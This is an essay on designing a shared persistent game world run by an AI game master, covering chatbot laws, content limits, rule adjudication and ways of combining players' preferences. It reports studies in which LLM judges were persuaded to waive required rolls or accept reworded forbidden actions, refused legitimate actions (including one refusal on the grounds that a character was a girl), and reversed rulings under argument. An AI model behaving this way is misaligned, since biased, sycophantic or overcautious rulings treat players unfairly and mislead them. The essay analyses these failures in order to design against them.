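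California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers AI that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. A barkeep who remembers a player and asks after her family could well qualify. The law exempts a video game bot only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game master that answers anything a player types would struggle to meet that test, because even a grieving widow in the story would have to change the subject if a player asked how she had been sleeping.

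An operator covered by the law must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. When it knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions.

California will soon replace its rules for minors with stricter ones. Under a law signed in September, operators must either determine every user's age or protect every user as if they were a child (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. They include a risk assessment before release, independent audits and safer default settings for children, with lasting conversational memory switched off. The video-game exemption remains. An operator that keeps minors out must check ages and publish its method, but is exempt from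 most of the other duties.

The memory rule is a problem for a persistent world. The record that a bridge burned down is probably not conversational memory, but the barkeep's recollection of what a child told him last week probably is. So a 14-year-old might return to a world where every building is still on record, but the characters they befriended don't remember their conversations.

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, could affect games even more. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), which works from the text of the bill, lists 12 kinds of features that a company may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age it hasn't checked. One is output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human, is alive or feels human emotions. Read literally, this bans nearly every non-player character, human or not. Another is the use of personal matters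 that the chatbot learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The bill has narrow exemptions for purposes such as customer service, but none for games. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

No court or regulator has yet said whether New York's law applies to a game. The bill's text and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* both give a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny also saw a news report that gave 1 June. Under the law, companies can't accept a user's own word that they are an adult. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identification, and delete the data afterwards. Eichen and Leong add that Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public.

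The safest course for an operator with players in these states is to run an adults-only world with a proper age check. This shuts out teenagers who would have played happily and safely. The alternative is a separate world for minors, but until New York clarifies its law, an operator can't be sure the law allows such a world to contain people.

### Why the strictest player can't decide for 200

If each of $n$ players independently rules out a subject with probability $p$, and one objection is enough to ban it, the subject remains allowed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The first row of the table is for a subject that one player in 20 would rule out ($p = 0.05$).

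| Chance that a player rules it out | Survives among 5 | Survives among 20 | Survives among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

Players around a table lose little under Edwards's rule. A group of five will probably keep the subject, and if they lose it, they know they gave it up for a friend. In a group of 200, the same subject has about one chance in 28,500 of being kept.

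Stavropoulos points out that almost anything can be a trigger, and describes someone whose trauma from a car accident is brought back by snow rather than by cars. Four friends can easily avoid snow by setting their story in summer, but in a world shared by 200 players, the same rule would let one player's limit remove winter for the other 199.

A persistent world also keeps admitting new players, each of whom can add a content limit. Nobody has much reason to remove one, so the permitted content would shrink over time. A group that began with a war story could end up unable to depict war.

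Real players' objections are not independent. People who dislike torture tend to avoid worlds that advertise it, so those who do join will object less often. But for a subject to have the same 77% chance of drawing no objections among 200 players as among five, the rate of objection would have to fall from one player in 20 to about one in 780, and self-selection can't lower it that far.

The strictest-player rule still makes sense inside a party while its members travel together. Dara's line then restricts four other people, who can talk to her or join another party. Outside the party, a player's line should change only what that player encounters.

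### Four ways to share a world

**Warnings on entry** take the least work of any measure. StartPlaying's *Safety Tools Explained* describes how game masters put content warnings in their listings on that site, where players find games to join. The operator of a persistent world could post warnings for the whole world and for each region. But warnings go out of date as players change the world, and they can reveal what is about to happen. If a warning about betrayal appeared on Friday morning, Ana would know that Eli was about to open the castle to the baron. The operator should tell every player when they join that betrayal can happen, and give no further warning on the day.

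**Rated areas** keep strong content in certain places. A border region could have realistic war while the capital stays suitable for teenagers, just as some online games separate players who want to fight each other from those who don't. This divides the players, because a party can go only where its most restricted member may go, and players in the capital miss the main war if it happens in the border region. When players bring strong content into a milder area, the game master should tone it down, for example by describing a severed head that Ben carries into the capital as a heavy sack.

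When minors and adults share a world, the content rating should depend on the place rather than on who is present. If the story became milder every time a particular player walked in, the adults could work out that the player was a child. The operator should set each region's rating in advance and keep minors out of regions rated above their limit.

**Veils** keep the facts of a scene but remove the detail. White quotes a player who gets anxious in crowds and wants to avoid detailed descriptions of hot, damp bodies pressing from every side, but doesn't want every crowd removed from the campaign. A veil does this, but if it applies to everyone, players who enjoy vivid description lose out. One of Stavropoulos's friends also feels less safe with veils, because they seem to put keeping the game moving ahead of helping a person in distress.

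**Narration for each player** avoids imposing one person's veil on the rest. The game master can use the same separate accounts that protect players' secrets to respect their content limits. For example, the world state might record that the cellar holds four large animals that climb walls and have a poisonous bite. Ben reads about spiders, and Dara reads about pale lizards.

This fails when Ben shouts, "Burn the webs!" because Dara's lizards have no webs. The software could rewrite Ben's words for her, but people need to trust that they are reading what their friends wrote. It would be better to hide the word and show Dara that it is hidden, so she can reveal it or ask Ben what to do. The operator also pays for five accounts of the scene even when there are no secrets to keep, and each extra account is another chance for the model to contradict itself.

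Some subjects have no harmless substitute like the lizards. Suppose the mayor's son has died, and Dara has a line at the death of children. If her account says he has moved away, she may set off to look for him. The game master can instead tell her that the mayor is in mourning and leave it there. Players' accounts can differ in how much detail they give and how things look, but they should agree on anything a player might act on.

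A sensible starting point combines a short, public list of subjects that never appear anywhere, a rating for each region, warnings when players join, and personal veils that the game master applies without comment. No study has tested this combination in a persistent world with an AI game master, so the operator should expect to revise it.

Another advantage of personal limits is that players gain little by lying about them. If Dara's limit could remove fighting from the whole world, she might claim a fear of swords just to get more intrigue. A limit that only removes descriptions of swordplay from her own screen wouldn't get her that, so the game master never has to ask whether her fear is real.

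The X-Card needs the same protection. Suppose Ana is losing a duel with a player from another party and presses the button. She should be able to do so at any time, and the description should stop at once. But the other player has nearly won, so ordinary code can finish the duel with the usual dice and show Ana only the result, such as a loss of 40 gold pieces. If the result itself distresses her, as her character's capture might, the game can replace it with another loss of about the same size.

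### What earlier players leave behind

In the world's eighth month, a player named Finn joins and sets human remains as a hard limit. Six months earlier, Ben hung the captain's skeleton in a cage at the crossroads. Other players now use it as a landmark, and one has founded a small religion around it, so removing it for Finn would take it away from everyone else.

If the world state holds only the finished paragraph about the skeleton, the game master has nothing else to offer Finn. The world state should instead hold plain facts labeled by subject: an iron cage, human remains, put there by Ben. The game master can then write a description that suits each reader. Finn reads about an iron cage hanging at a crossroads and can still follow directions to turn left at the cage.

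Text that players wrote is harder to handle, because a new description would no longer be their text. If somebody has carved a gruesome poem into the cage, the game master can tell Finn that his limits hide a carving and let him choose whether to read it. If the poem contains a clue to buried treasure, Finn should get the clue without the rest of the poem, so that his limits don't put him at a disadvantage.

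When the operator adds a new subject to its list, somebody has to label months of old material. A language model can do most of the labeling, but it will miss things, so players need the X-Card even in places that are supposed to be safe for them.

Sheldon recommends Rewind for small adjustments, because even a small change to past events can have large effects. At a table, the group can work out those effects together. In a persistent world, Finn may want to undo a scene in which Ben won a sword that a merchant has since sold. One workable rule lets players rewind a scene until somebody outside it has acted on its result. After that, the game master can stop describing the event to Finn, but it stays in the record.

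### How to decline

An AI game master can refuse a player's action within the story or outside it. If Ben tries to torture a prisoner in a region where torture isn't allowed, a guard could walk in and send everyone away. This keeps the story moving, but Ben may think he was unlucky and try again once the guard has left. Outside the story, the game master can explain the rule to Ben in a private note and ask what he would like to do instead. This is less elegant than sending in a guard, but it makes clear to Ben that torture isn't allowed there.

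The game master can decline within the story when it is only avoiding a subject. If Ben asks an innkeeper for the details of a murder, she can say she would rather not talk about it. When a player has clearly tried to do something forbidden, the game master should say outside the story that it isn't allowed, at least the second time, so that the player can tell a content limit from a failed action.

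The other four players shouldn't lose their turns because of Ben's attempt. If the software sends everybody's actions to the model in one message, a refusal may stop all five from acting. The operator should check each action separately and pass the acceptable ones to the model. Ana still searches the room and Eli still reads the captain's papers. Ben keeps his turn too and can choose something else, such as threatening to sell the prisoner's horse.

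If the limit comes from another player, the note shouldn't identify them. Sheldon's lists omit names on the same principle. But in a party of two, Ben would know at once who set the limit. A long shared list offers some protection, especially if the game master includes common subjects by default, because then a listed subject isn't proof that anyone present asked for it.

Sometimes the game master has to step out of the story to protect a player. If a player writes that she wants to jump from the bridge, she may be speaking as her character or as herself. The game master can ask her privately, outside the story, which she meant, and give her contact details for a crisis service if there is any doubt. An unnecessary question would briefly break her immersion, which is much less serious than missing a real risk of suicide.

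In April 2021, Latitude added a filter to AI Dungeon, which then relied on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, because some players had used the game to produce sexual stories about children. Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* the following month that players complained of false alarms, including one over a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Many were angrier that Latitude's staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged. The ban was right, but the filter was clumsy, and players hadn't expected anyone to read what they wrote alone. Later that year, Latitude said it would no longer suspend players over unpublished solo stories and would instead prevent the AI from writing the forbidden material.

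An operator can follow that approach for most limits, since nobody has to investigate text that the AI never writes. But in a persistent world, unlike a solo story, players also write to each other, and blocking the AI's output doesn't stop a message that Ben sends to Finn. Staff will sometimes have to read such messages, and players should know before they join when that can happen and who will read them.

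## Ruling on what players attempt

Most of what players type breaks no content limit. When Ana wants to climb a castle wall or Dara wants to forge the baron's seal, the game master has to decide whether they can and what happens if they fail. Those rulings should be consistent, so that the same attempt in the same circumstances gets the same treatment. They should also be impartial, based on the facts of the world and the character's abilities, with no extra help for a charming or stubborn player.

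### Rules and rulings

Kriegsspiel, a nineteenth-century game for studying military tactics, had such slow and detailed rules that many players began exploiting them to win. In the 1870s, Verdy du Vernois developed a free version, in which an umpire decided outcomes from experience, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*.

Some role-playing groups follow the same idea under the slogan "rulings, not rules". *Principia Apocrypha*, a guide to old-style play, advises game masters to handle gaps in the rules by making a common-sense ruling and moving on, even if the ruling isn't perfect. This lets players try actions the rules don't cover.

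In The Alexandrian's *Rules vs. Rulings?* (2009), Justin Alexander objects that players can't make informed decisions if the same action works differently on different days. To be consistent, a game master has to turn each ruling into a house rule and keep track of it, and rules made in a hurry often have unintended effects.

Rulings that are each reasonable can be unfair together. Alexander Macris gives an example in The Escapist's *Judgment Day After Day*. A fighter wants to jump a chasm, the rules don't cover jumping, and the game master asks for a roll against Dexterity, which the fighter makes. A wizard follows, and this time the game master decides that jumping takes Strength, which the wizard lacks. When the party returns two weeks later, the game master gives everyone a two-in-six chance of falling, including a character so strong and agile that they would have had only a 10% chance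 of failing either earlier roll.

At a table, five people might notice an inconsistent ruling. In a world of 200, players will compare outcomes in a group chat the same evening, and somebody will ask why a lock required a roll of 15 when a friend opened it with a 9. Fixed rules hold up better under comparison, but they leave gaps, and one player who finds a loophole can tell the other 199. The *standard rules* for live role-playing games at MIT let game masters break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit, but require rulings to apply equally to everyone.

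In a persistent world, the operator should write fixed rules for anything that happens every day or takes something from another player, such as combat, theft and locks. The game master can rule on the rest, as long as it remembers what it decided.

### Three checks on every change

In the tavern example earlier, code gathered the relevant facts, the language model proposed a change, and code checked the change and saved it. Huang and colleagues call these four steps Plan-Diff-Validate-Apply, a diff being programmers' word for a list of changes. At the Validate step, each change $\delta$ has to pass three checks:

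$$\text{Valid}(\delta) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta) \land \text{PermOK}(\delta, c) \land \text{RuleOK}(\delta, \mathcal{R})$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", $c$ stands for the permissions of whoever proposes the change, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the rules of the game. The schema check tests whether the change has a valid form. The holder of a sword must be a character or a place, so "holder: Tuesday" fails. The permission check tests whether this actor may alter this record, and it fails unless somebody has granted permission. Ana can change her own position but not the contents of Ben's purse. The rule check tests whether the game allows the change, for instance whether the sword is within reach.

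Now suppose the sword lies on an altar, with Ana and Ben on either side. Both type that they take it, less than a second apart. The model proposes two changes, one making Ana the holder and the other making Ben the holder. Both changes have the right form, both characters may pick up objects that nobody owns, and both are within reach. Because the formula checks each change separately, both pass, even though they can't both happen.

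If the code then saves both changes in order, Ben's overwrites Ana's, even though Ana has already read that she took the sword. If the world state lists belongings under each character instead of a holder under each object, Ana and Ben each end up with a copy of the sword.

In Huang and colleagues' design, a single program does all the writing for a turn and saves it in one step, so two writes can't corrupt the record. It still doesn't settle who gets the sword. For that, the operator could add a contest:

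1. Code collects every action in the scene for ten seconds, so that a fast connection gives no advantage.
2. It finds two changes to the same object and rolls a 20-sided die for each character, adding agility. Ana gets 11 plus 3, and Ben gets 15 plus 1.
3. Ben wins by 16 to 14. Code checks his change again, in case something else has moved the sword, and saves it.
4. The model writes an account for each player. Ana reads that Ben got there first.

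The game master has to write the narration after the proposed changes have been checked. Huang and colleagues' model writes its narration together with the proposed changes, before the checks, and nothing checks the narration itself. In one of their sessions, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other and back over 24 turns. A solo player might not mind such an error, but two players who have each read that they hold the same sword will argue over who has it.

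The formula lets each valid change through separately, so a trade can be left half finished. If Ana buys the sword for 40 coins and only the payment passes, she loses the coins and doesn't get the sword. The operator should link the two changes so that they pass or fail together.

Huang and colleagues plan to compare their single-player system with an ordinary chatbot that keeps no record of the world, in a player study with three 20-minute sessions of each. The study will measure players' experience and their attachment to their characters, so even a good result wouldn't show whether two rival players accept a ruling.

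The rule check also covers only written rules. Whether Ana needs a die roll to climb the wall may depend on the rain, the bricks and how she climbs, and a language model usually makes that decision.

### Players who argue well

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on whether a player's action needs a roll in *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop horror game. Each model read a description of the true situation and a player's statement, then made the decision. Experienced human players and game masters had checked the correct answers. The same attempt was worded in four ways. A player might simply try to climb a wall, claim to be an expert climber, argue that the rough bricks make it easy, or skip over the danger and announce success.

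| Wording | Needed rolls waived, average | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| Claims expertise | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Skips over the danger | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| Gives a plausible reason | 17% | 9% | 43% |

Almost all the mistakes favoured the player. On average, the models waived 9.26% of the necessary rolls and demanded only 0.08% of the unnecessary ones. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored best. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, came second.

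These rates don't predict how often real players would get away with it, because AI models wrote the statements. Statements by Gemini 3.5 Flash led to errors 17% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4, partly because the situations Gemini invented were harder to judge. Chen and colleagues also left out social skills such as persuasion, on which human game masters often disagree.

Still, the pattern matters in a shared world, where one player's free success could lose another party its castle. Suppose 200 players each make ten risky attempts in an evening. At Claude Sonnet 5's rates, the game master would wrongly waive about 17 rolls if everyone used plain wording, and about 188 if everyone had learned to add a plausible reason. Players who write in a second language would probably get fewer of these free successes.

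Treasure Trap, a live role-playing society in Durham, notes in its referee guidelines that some players accept the system as written while others always request special powers. It tells referees to cater for those who ask without seeming unfair to those who don't.

A player who mentions a wall's rough bricks when trying to climb it should get some credit. The fair way to give it is to treat the roughness as a fact about the wall. If the world state already includes rough bricks, they make the climb easier for everyone, including players who don't mention them. If the world state doesn't describe the bricks, the game master can decide how rough they are and save the answer, so the next climber benefits too.

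### A separate judge

A common defence is to have a second model judge each action before it reaches the narrator. In *CriticaLLM*, the judge receives the player's text, the surroundings and the state of the game. It checks, for example, whether the character has a key, then either passes the action on or rejects it with an explanation.

Berlaimont and colleagues tried 11 kinds of persuasion on this judge, including flattery, begging, urgency and lies about the rulebook. They wrote ten prompts of each kind and ran each one 20 times. The judge refused most of them. In *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Vanwichelen and Berlaimont (2025) report that persuasion changed 8% to 22% of verdicts, depending on the model. Begging almost never worked. The most effective method was to reword the forbidden action, for example from opening a door to activating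 "the access mechanism to the next room".

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the four models, gave in most often. All four are now old, and most are small by today's standards. Chen and colleagues' results are a better guide to current models, and they also show that a good argument can still persuade a model.

Nine experienced players tried *CriticaLLM*, and its judge refused at least one action by each of them. Six thought the refusals were mostly legitimate, and six said the checks helped immersion, but six also found the checks fairly easy to get around. Five felt that the system mostly failed to understand what they were trying to do.

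So the judge could be too strict with honest players and too easy on dishonest ones. In one *Star Wars*-themed game, the narrator put an enemy spaceship in a dungeon, and the judge refused every sword attack because a sword can't damage a spaceship. In another, it wouldn't let a character shoot an arrow at a ghost, since ghosts aren't physical. The judge should have gone by the rules of the game, even though both refusals make sense in the real world. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont suggest that a judge should propose an acceptable alternative whenever it refuses, though they didn't have time to build this.

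### Who the character is

The judge's worst ruling concerned a character called Eolande, who wanted to leave her group and explore the dungeon. The judge refused, explaining that "Eolande is a girl" and that exploring alone was therefore not recommended. It allowed the same action when the researchers tried it with a male character.

This is only one case from an old model. But in a persistent world, a game master that made the same ruling for months would keep female characters away from any treasure off the main path. Those characters' players might never learn that other characters could go there.

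Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAMER*, measured this kind of bias in characters that language models play. They used three settings:

- **Transaction:** a merchant offers a customer a discount of anything from 0% to 100%.
- **Cooperation:** a team captain divides 100 action points among the members.
- **Competition:** a character decides whether to cooperate with another, raid them or stay neutral.

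The situation stayed the same while the characters' class (their occupation, such as warrior), race, age or nationality changed. Some of these identities were real and others came from fantasy and science-fiction games. A model without bias would make the same decision every time. The researchers' measure, FairMCV, turns the variation in its decisions into a score:

$$\text{FairMCV} = \frac{1}{1 + \log\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C)}}{\lVert \mu \rVert}\right)}$$

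Here $\mu$ is the average decision and $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C)}$ is the spread of decisions around it. For the merchant, who names a single number, the fraction is the standard deviation of the discounts divided by their average. If identity makes no difference, the fraction is zero and the score is 1, or 100%. If the discounts average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the fraction is 0.2 and the score, computed with the natural logarithm, is about 85%.

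Seven models had average fairness scores between 76.9% (Grok-4-Fast) and 85.9% (LLaMA-3.1-8B). For a merchant with an average discount of 50%, those scores would correspond to spreads of about 18 and 9 percentage points. Shi and colleagues count a model as fair above 95%, and no model's average reached that level. Models were most biased in competition and generally more even-handed when dividing points among a team.

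Instructing the models to ignore identity helped only a little. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average score by 5.7 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B's by 2.1, but it made DeepSeek's merchants treat customers of different ages less consistently. The paper's abstract links larger models to worse bias, but its results show no clear effect of size, and seven models are too few to tell.

FairMCV measures only consistency, so a character that raids everybody scores 100%, and a low score doesn't show who lost out. It also tests how characters behave, which is not quite the same as how a referee rules. No written rule called for keeping Eolande from exploring, but some unequal treatment does belong in the story. A town at war with the elves, for example, may well charge elves more. The operator should include such prejudices in the world's public description, so that players know about them before they create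 an elf.

### Hiding what the judge doesn't need

The surest way to stop a judge model from using a character's gender is to leave the gender out of the prompt, which works much better than asking the model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models read a scenario, then received a version without race or gender and had to judge only the second version. Their answers were still biased because the original was still in the conversation.

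*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) compares the two approaches on question-answering and safety tests. Removing irrelevant identity details before the model answered cut the differences between groups by 57% to 89% on four tests. Instructions in the prompt cut them by 73% on one test but by only about 10% on two others.

A game can remove a player's identity and rhetoric in one step by rewriting the action before judging it. Bicking, a programmer who built a single-player text adventure called Intra, has a model restate the player's input as an attempt. If a player writes that two characters get into a disagreement, the game records that the player attempts to provoke one. Ana might write that she, the finest climber in the north, skips up a wall because its rough bricks make it child's play. The judge would then read that a character with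 a climbing skill of 12 and no rope attempts to climb a four-metre brick wall in the rain.

The rewriting model should supply only the action. Code can look up the character's skill, the rope and the wall in the world state, which a player's boasting can't change. If the character's body matters, the judge can receive only the relevant fact, such as whether the character fits through a 40-centimetre drain.

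### Open dice

Bicking's game also has the model describe what success and failure would look like, and rate the difficulty, before it considers the die roll. That makes it harder for the model to soften a failure afterwards. But the model may still ignore the roll for the sake of the plot. In a shared world, code should roll the die and determine the result, and the model should narrate it.

Everyone in the scene should see the difficulty, the bonuses and the number rolled. A commenter on Alexander's post complained that games without dice "become an exercise in convincing the GM". Public dice remove most of the reason to try to persuade the GM. Some rolls have to stay private for a while, because if Ana searches for a trap and sees a difficulty of 15, she knows there is one. The game can show her those numbers once the trap is revealed.

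Dice help only if the game master calls for a roll, and the models in Chen and colleagues' test misjudged when to do so. The operator should therefore also keep a list of actions that always need a roll, such as picking a lock or stealing from another player.

### When two players disagree

Suppose Ana says she blocked the doorway before Ben ran through it, and Ben says he was already inside. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how models decide between two sides. They took 15 real court cases on which the judges had disagreed and had AI advocates of different ability argue each side. They then tested 20 model set-ups as judges. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the model set-up. Swapping the order of the two arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts.

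Hard legal cases have no agreed answer, so a game master with a good log should do better on the doorway case. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of AI models acting as jurors, also found that early impressions tend to persist. The operator can easily guard against the effect of order by running the judgment twice, putting a different player's statement first each time, and rolling a die if the verdicts differ.

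Players shouldn't be able to argue with the judge in a running conversation. In one of Suttle and Lillis's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in 55% of trials when a user argued against a decision it had just given. When it received the same argument without its earlier decision, it reached a different decision in only 11% of trials. Some other models showed the opposite pattern, so an operator has to test its own model. A player who still thinks a ruling is wrong should be able to make a formal appeal to somebody else.

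### Reasons and precedents

Berlaimont and colleagues discovered the ruling against Eolande because the judge had to give a reason. A log should record that reason, everything the judge received, the rule it applied, the difficulty and the roll. The reason isn't enough by itself, because Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's verdict occasionally contradicted the reasoning before it. A judge could also cite "safety" to refuse Eolande without mentioning her gender. Paired tests, which change only who the character is, can catch that.

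The log can also supply precedents. Macris writes down each ruling and either applies it to the next similar case or explains why the new case is different. Macris reports in a column for The Escapist that the collection ran to 27 pages after 67 sessions in 18 months. At that rate, forty parties of five would fill 1,080 pages in the same period, minus any overlap between their rulings.

Nobody will read the whole record, so it has to be searchable. When a player attempts something new, code can find the few most similar rulings and give them to the judge, which must follow them or state the fact that makes this case different. The ruling on the chasm might be that jumping a five-metre gap takes an agility roll and that heavy armour makes it harder. Given that ruling, the judge would have had the wizard roll against the same ability as the fighter.

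Precedents can also spread a mistake, because a careless first ruling becomes the model for later ones. Staff should therefore review the entries that the game master uses most often. When one turns out to be wrong, Tabletop Gaming (2022) favours a policy from the war game *Advanced Squad Leader*, which is to let the results of the mistake stand and use the correct rule from then on. Ana would keep the tower she took by an overly easy climb, but the next climb would be harder for everyone. The operator should announce the change to all players at the same time, so that nobody benefits from hearing about it first.

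Players should be able to search the record too, but it mustn't reveal what others are doing. If an entry on forging a baron's seal appears the day after Dara forges one, the baron's allies will start checking their letters. The game master can apply the ruling straight away but should publish it only after the forgery is discovered, with names and places left out.

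## Choosing when players want different things

Before the game master can make a consistent ruling on what happens when Ana storms a castle, somebody has to decide that the evening will be about storming a castle. Suppose the party has just arrived in the baron's city, and the game master can prepare a siege, an intrigue at court or an expedition into unmapped hills for tonight, but only one of them. Ana, Ben and Chen want the siege, Dara and Eli want the intrigue, and nobody is excited about the expedition. All five have equal authority here. The game master has to find out how much each player wants each option and then apply an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several players' preferences into one choice.

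### Finding out what players want

Research on games that adapt to their players has mostly dealt with one player at a time, and even one player's tastes are hard to infer. *Experience Management in Multi-player Games* (Zhu and Ontañón, 2019) calls merging several players' preferences an open problem.

The game master can ask players to score each option from 1 to 10. But *Group modeling*, Judith Masthoff's 2004 study of television for groups, points out that people use such scales differently. A 7 from Pete, who is always negative, may be higher praise than a 9 from Tim, who likes everything. Answers also depend on who else is present. A teenager may happily watch a programme with younger siblings but not with friends, and Ben may claim to love intrigue when Dara is listening.

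Asking only whether each player prefers the siege or the intrigue won't tell the game master how much they care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split into two passionate camps. In some mathematical models, two comparisons per person are enough. The time people take to answer can also show how strongly they feel. With five players, it is easier to ask each one to score both options.

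Watching how people play avoids these questions. Zhu and Ontañón mention PaSSAGE, a system that can detect that a player prefers talking to fighting and change the story to suit. But in a group, behaviour is weaker evidence of what a player likes. Eli may have fought at the toll bridge only because the other four were fighting. What he does alone is better evidence, and so is what he avoids, since dislikes are often easier to detect than likes. An AI can also misread its players. Berlaimont and colleagues think such mistakes kept *CriticaLLM*'s story from adapting over the long term.

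A list of player types can help the game master make a first guess at what a new player wants. Bartle's *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades* sorts players of MUDs, the text-only forerunners of today's online worlds, by whether they prefer acting or interacting and whether they are more interested in the world or in other players. Achievers act on the world and explorers interact with it, while killers act on other players and socialisers interact with them. The game designer Robin Laws proposed seven types of tabletop player in a 2002 guide for game masters, including the butt-kicker, who wants a fight, and the storyteller, who wants the plot to move.

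*Background to Players Who Suit MUDs* traces Bartle's list to his summary of a long discussion among the "wizzes", or senior players, of a single game, MUD2, rather than to a survey. A type also describes what a player usually wants, but the game master needs to know what they want tonight. Ana is usually a butt-kicker, but if the baron's spymaster has just murdered her character's brother, she may want the intrigue more than Dara does. The game master should drop its guess as soon as a player says or does something that contradicts it.

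### Four rules and three winners

Suppose the players have given these scores honestly.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dara | Eli | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Intrigue | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 | 2,700 |
| Expedition | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1,024 |

Under majority rule, the option that more than half the players like best wins, which is the siege. The other three rules use the scores. If $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s score for option $a$, they choose the option that achieves

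$$\max_a \sum_i u_i(a), \qquad \max_a \min_i u_i(a), \qquad \max_a \prod_i u_i(a)$$

- The highest sum adds up the scores. The siege wins again, by 32 to 29.
- Least misery compares the options by their lowest score, so it does the best it can for the unhappiest player. The expedition wins, because nobody scores it below 4.
- The highest product multiplies the scores. Economists name it after the mathematician John Nash. The intrigue wins with 2,700.

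When a player's score changes by some factor, the product changes by the same factor. Moving from the intrigue to the siege multiplies three players' scores by 3.3 each, which raises the product by a factor of about 37, but it divides the other two players' scores by 10 each, which lowers the product by a factor of 100.

Multiplying the scores also helps with people like Pete and Tim. If Ben is a harsh marker and halves all his scores, every product halves and the intrigue still wins. If the highest sum won instead, the same change would switch the winner, because the siege's total would drop to 27 and the intrigue's only to 27.5.

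The three scored rules belong to one family, as Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, point out. A single number, $\alpha$, sets how much inequality matters. In its usual form, the family ranks options by

$$W_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \sum_i u_i(a)^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the sum. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it ranks options as the product does, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches least misery. For this party, the siege wins when $\alpha$ is below about 0.48, the intrigue wins between about 0.48 and about 2.3, and the expedition wins above that.

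The operator can't work out which $\alpha$ to use from the scores. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different ways of combining preferences "encode different normative priorities". The operator should therefore choose a rule and tell the players what it is before anyone scores anything.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested how well four small language models applied rules like these to 1,000 invented groups, and accuracy began to fall beyond 100 ratings. A larger model would probably do better, but 200 players scoring three options produce 600 ratings, which a few lines of code can add or multiply without error.

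### How people choose for a group

Masthoff gave 39 students the ratings of three fictional viewers for ten video clips and asked which clips the three should watch together. Two viewers gave clip A a 10 and the third gave it a 1. Clip F got 9, 9 and 8. Two of the three viewers preferred A to F, but almost all the students chose F first.

Seven students followed the highest average exactly. Five followed least misery exactly, and six more came close. Another five used the average but left out any clip that somebody hated. Eight students cared enough about equality to give up enjoyment for it, choosing a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 before one rated 6, 9 and 7, although nobody liked the first clip better.

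In a second experiment, 22 university staff judged lists of clips that different rules had produced. Only the product's list led every participant who saw it to rate all three viewers' satisfaction at 4 or more out of 7. Each list had only seven or eight judges, so the result is modest. The viewers' problem was also easier than the party's, because clip F pleased all of them, whereas the party's only compromise is an expedition that everybody rates 4.

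Moore and colleagues studied harder conflicts by asking American adults to pick the best compromise among three health-care proposals when the sum and the product favored different ones. For example, one proposal might save three equal-sized groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, while another saved each group $51. When participants saw only the numbers, 54% of their answers were the proposal with the highest product and 17% the one with the highest sum. With charts, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%. Participants also preferred the product to least misery.

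Without charts, people often struggled. Even when the sum and the product had the same winner, only 42% of answers matched it. The participants also had no stake in the outcome. If the game master used the product tonight, it would run the intrigue against the wishes of Ana, Ben and Chen, three of the five players, who might be less generous to the minority than the participants were.

### When one player exaggerates

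Suppose Ana learns how the game master combines the scores. She reports 10 for the siege and 0 for both the intrigue and the expedition, which reduces the product and the lowest score of each to 0. The siege still has a product of 1,000 and a lowest score of 1, so it wins under both rules. Ana is in the majority, but she has used rules meant to protect minorities to veto the other two options.

Moore and colleagues allow no scores below 1, because the product breaks down there. Even with this minimum, if Ana reports 1 instead of 0, the siege still wins under the product, with 1,000 to the intrigue's 900. Under least misery, all three options tie at 1. If zeros are allowed, Dara can reply with a 0 for the siege, but then every option scores 0 under both rules, and neither gives the party a decision.

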